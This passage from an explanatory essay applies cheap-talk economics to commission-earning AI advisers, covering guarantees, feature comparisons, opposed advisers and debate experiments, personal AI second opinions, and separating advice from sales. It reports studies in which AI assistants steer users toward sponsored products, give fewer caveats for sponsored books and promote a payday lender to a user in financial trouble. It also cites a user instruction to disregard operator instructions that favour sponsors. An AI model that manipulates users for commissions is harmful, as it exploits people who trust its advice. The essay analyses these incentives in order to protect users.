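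Suppose an adviser faces the Brier penalty but earns 0.002 for each extra percentage point of confidence it states. It does best by adding 10 points to its true confidence, and an advisee who knows this can read "80%" as 70%. But an adviser who believes 92% and one who believes 98% will both say "100%", because neither has room to add 10 points. Kartik finds the same general pattern. Advisers lower on the scale exaggerate, but an advisee can still work out what they believe. Those near the top bunch together at the highest claims, so the most persuasive statements reveal the least about what the adviser believes.

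A company can attach a cost to a particular claim by offering a guarantee. Suppose the shopping assistant earns $30 per sale, and the product has a 99%, 60% or 21% chance of being suitable. If the assistant says "99% sure" and the product proves unsuitable, the operator must pay the customer $100.

| True chance that the product is suitable | Operator's expected profit from saying "99% sure" |
|---|---|
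| 99% | $29 |
| 60% | −$10 |
| 21% | −$49 |

The assistant now has a reason to say "99% sure" only when it is true, so customers can believe the claim. Any payout between $75 and $3,000 would have this effect. This payout depends on what the assistant said, unlike the cost of returned products in the earlier example.

The guarantee works only if customers claim it. If one in eight disappointed customers does, the payout must exceed $600 to keep the assistant honest. A large payout would also tempt customers to call a suitable product unsuitable, and the two sides may disagree about what "suitable" means.

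Penalties for false statements don't cover omissions. The adviser in Mahmud and colleagues' game left out unfavourable facts, and the persuasive chatbots gave caveats less often for sponsored books.

A rule could require a shop to give the same facts about every product, including price, return rate and commission, so a missing fact would be easy to notice. The shop would still choose which products to list and how warmly to describe them.

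### Why comparisons can be more credible than praise

An assistant that only wants a sale may be able to compare the features of a single product credibly, just as the earlier seller could credibly say which of two products was better. Suppose the quality of a laptop's battery and that of its screen are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer values them equally. If the assistant says the battery is better, the customer should expect a quality of 2/3 for the battery and 1/3 for the screen. Praising one feature lowers the customer's opinion of the other, so the expected total is 1 whichever feature the assistant names, and it gains nothing by lying.

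Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that an adviser whose goal doesn't depend on the facts can always make some credible comparison, as long as there is more than one thing to compare. But the customer may not be able to take that comparison literally. For example, if a shopping assistant knows that a customer cares mostly about the battery, it has a reason to name the battery as a product's best feature every time. The customer therefore has to know what the adviser wants in order to interpret the comparison.

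This suggests asking for a comparison before revealing any preferences. Readers in the book experiment revealed theirs first, which let the persuasive chatbot tailor its praise to their tastes. But comparisons have a major limitation, because knowing that the battery is better than the screen doesn't show whether either is any good.

### Advisers with opposing interests

Whether a second adviser helps depends on how its interests differ from the first one's. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) extended the cheap-talk model to two fully informed advisers who speak one after the other, and showed that the advisee gains nothing by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction. In the home-insurance example, a customer with one chatbot whose bias is 0.04 would learn no more by adding another whose bias is 0.12, since both are biased towards selling extra cover.

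If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. They still don't reveal everything in one round of advice, but Krishna and Morgan show that they can in a longer debate that lets them rebut each other.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considers decisions with several parts. Suppose a customer must choose how much buildings cover and contents cover to buy. One adviser wants both amounts to be too high by the same margin. The other wants too much buildings cover and too little contents cover, by equal margins, so it has no reason to distort the total. The customer can ask the second adviser for the total and the first for the difference between the two amounts. With the total fixed, the first adviser can't get more of both, so it gains nothing by misstating the difference. The customer can then work out the right amount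 of each cover from the total and the difference.

Consulting two advisers works even when their biases are large, but the customer must know the direction of each bias, and both advisers must know the facts and not collude. Two shopping assistants that run on the same model and both earn commissions on expensive products would not meet these conditions.

### Opposed AI advisers before human judges

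AI safety researchers have tested a related arrangement called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. They hope it will let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer.

In the latest experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known topic in science or technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19.

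| Topic and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19, two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved judgments in both studies, but the comparison with a single adviser favors debate. Carro and colleagues had the single adviser argue for each answer equally often, so even a perfectly persuasive one would have left people right only half the time. People might be right more often with a real adviser that chose its own side. The debate group also started out less accurate than guessing, which left it more room to improve. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the difference in final accuracy between the two groups (57.6% compared with 48.8%) could be due to chance.

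*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes work by Khan and colleagues in which judges heard from a single model arguing alone. The judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. In a debate, an opposing adviser has a reason to point out what the first one leaves out.

People also had some sense of when a debate had helped them. Participants who judged debates directly ended with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those judgments were right. Combining several people's decisions and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65%.

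A busy customer might have their own AI assistant judge the debate instead, but this was less reliable. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Most other models changed little unless the researchers had first given them a belief about the topic.

### When an adviser expects a second opinion

Many people now check professional advice with a personal AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models a professional who can predict what the assistant will say. In the model, the client averages the available opinions, giving more weight to those they trust more, and doesn't try to work out the professional's motives.

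Suppose a financial planner wants a client to invest $600 a month, while the client and their AI assistant both think $500 is right. The client averages all the opinions they have, including their own. If the client never consults the assistant, the planner recommends $700, and the client settles on $600. If the client always consults it, the planner recommends $800. The average of $500, $800 and $500 is again $600, so consulting the assistant makes the planner's advice more extreme without protecting the client.

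The client is better off if the planner can't tell whether the client will consult the assistant. If the client does so half the time, the planner's best recommendation is about $731. The client then invests about $577 after consulting the assistant and $615 otherwise. An assistant whose answers are hard to predict also limits the planner's influence, because the planner can offset only what it expects the assistant to say.

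The model also includes a penalty for departing from a benchmark, such as a professional standard. Suppose the benchmark is $500, the client always checks, and the penalty is large enough to move the planner's advice halfway from $800 to the benchmark. The planner then recommends $650, and the client invests $550.

An honest professional has the same reason to exaggerate when the personal AI assistant is wrong. In the experiment that accompanies the model, with 69 participants, the researchers set one adviser's forecast to miss the truth by as much as the assistant's did, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging the two forecasts would have given the correct answer, but participants also gave weight to their own estimates.

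Many participants didn't get a second opinion when it took effort. In some rounds, they could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one, and 20 of the 69 participants didn't see the forecast in any of these rounds. The drop may not be entirely due to the extra effort, because some participants tried to type the code and failed, and the longer codes always came later.

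### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also change the task they give the adviser. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It then added one of four short instructions to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

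| User's added instruction | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The title overstates the table's effect. The most effective instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheaper one. That rule worked nearly as well without a table. Asking the model to be independent was much less effective, perhaps because this left the model to decide what independence required.

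A clear rule, such as picking the cheapest acceptable option, is useful when price decides the choice, but few people choose novels or doctors that way. For those choices, a table showing the same facts about each option could still help, though the model would decide which facts to include. An operator could also write stronger instructions to resist such requests, but the study didn't test this.

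Maier and colleagues doubt that this approach would help the users most at risk. When a user described serious financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of 1,000 trials. The researchers didn't test the added instructions in this situation, but they argue that someone in distress is unlikely to ask for a neutral comparison. They see safety training as the remaining protection.

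### Choosing an adviser and separating advice from sales

Another proposal is to let users choose which algorithm advises them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can recognise an algorithm that serves their interests. The final sample of 284 participants chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid up to $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much the participant should value them, given the participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

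With the platform's algorithm, participants chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average. They then received $1 that they could spend on changing the odds of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. On average, they paid $0.14 to favour the one that served their interests, which raised its chance from 50% to 57%.

Schleef set the price so high that, judged by the money at stake, nobody should have paid anything, so the small amount people paid doesn't show that they undervalue good advice. It is more revealing that people who gained more from the better algorithm paid hardly any more for it. Their gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. After twenty rounds, people apparently still hadn't learned how much the better algorithm was worth to them.

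A stronger version of the proposal would separate the adviser from the seller. According to Schleef, Resnick and Varian imagined in 1997 that online shops and recommendation systems would belong to different companies, so that shoppers could take their preferred recommender from shop to shop. Large platforms instead built recommenders into their shops. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans large platforms from favouring their own products, but the ban is hard to enforce, partly because even an unbiased algorithm may learn from sales that a biased one influenced.

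Separating the adviser from the shop would remove the incentive created by the shop's commission, but the adviser would still need an income. Referral fees from sellers would bring back the original conflict. If users paid a subscription, the adviser would gain by keeping them satisfied, which can reward agreeing with them and sounding confident.

An honest adviser also has to convince people that it is honest. In the shopping example, fully honest advice is worth about $32 per customer. If customers think there is only an even chance that a supposedly independent adviser is honest, its advice is worth about $6 to them. An honest adviser that costs $10 per customer to run would then lose its customers to free assistants that earn commissions, even though those customers would gain by paying for it if they knew it was honest.
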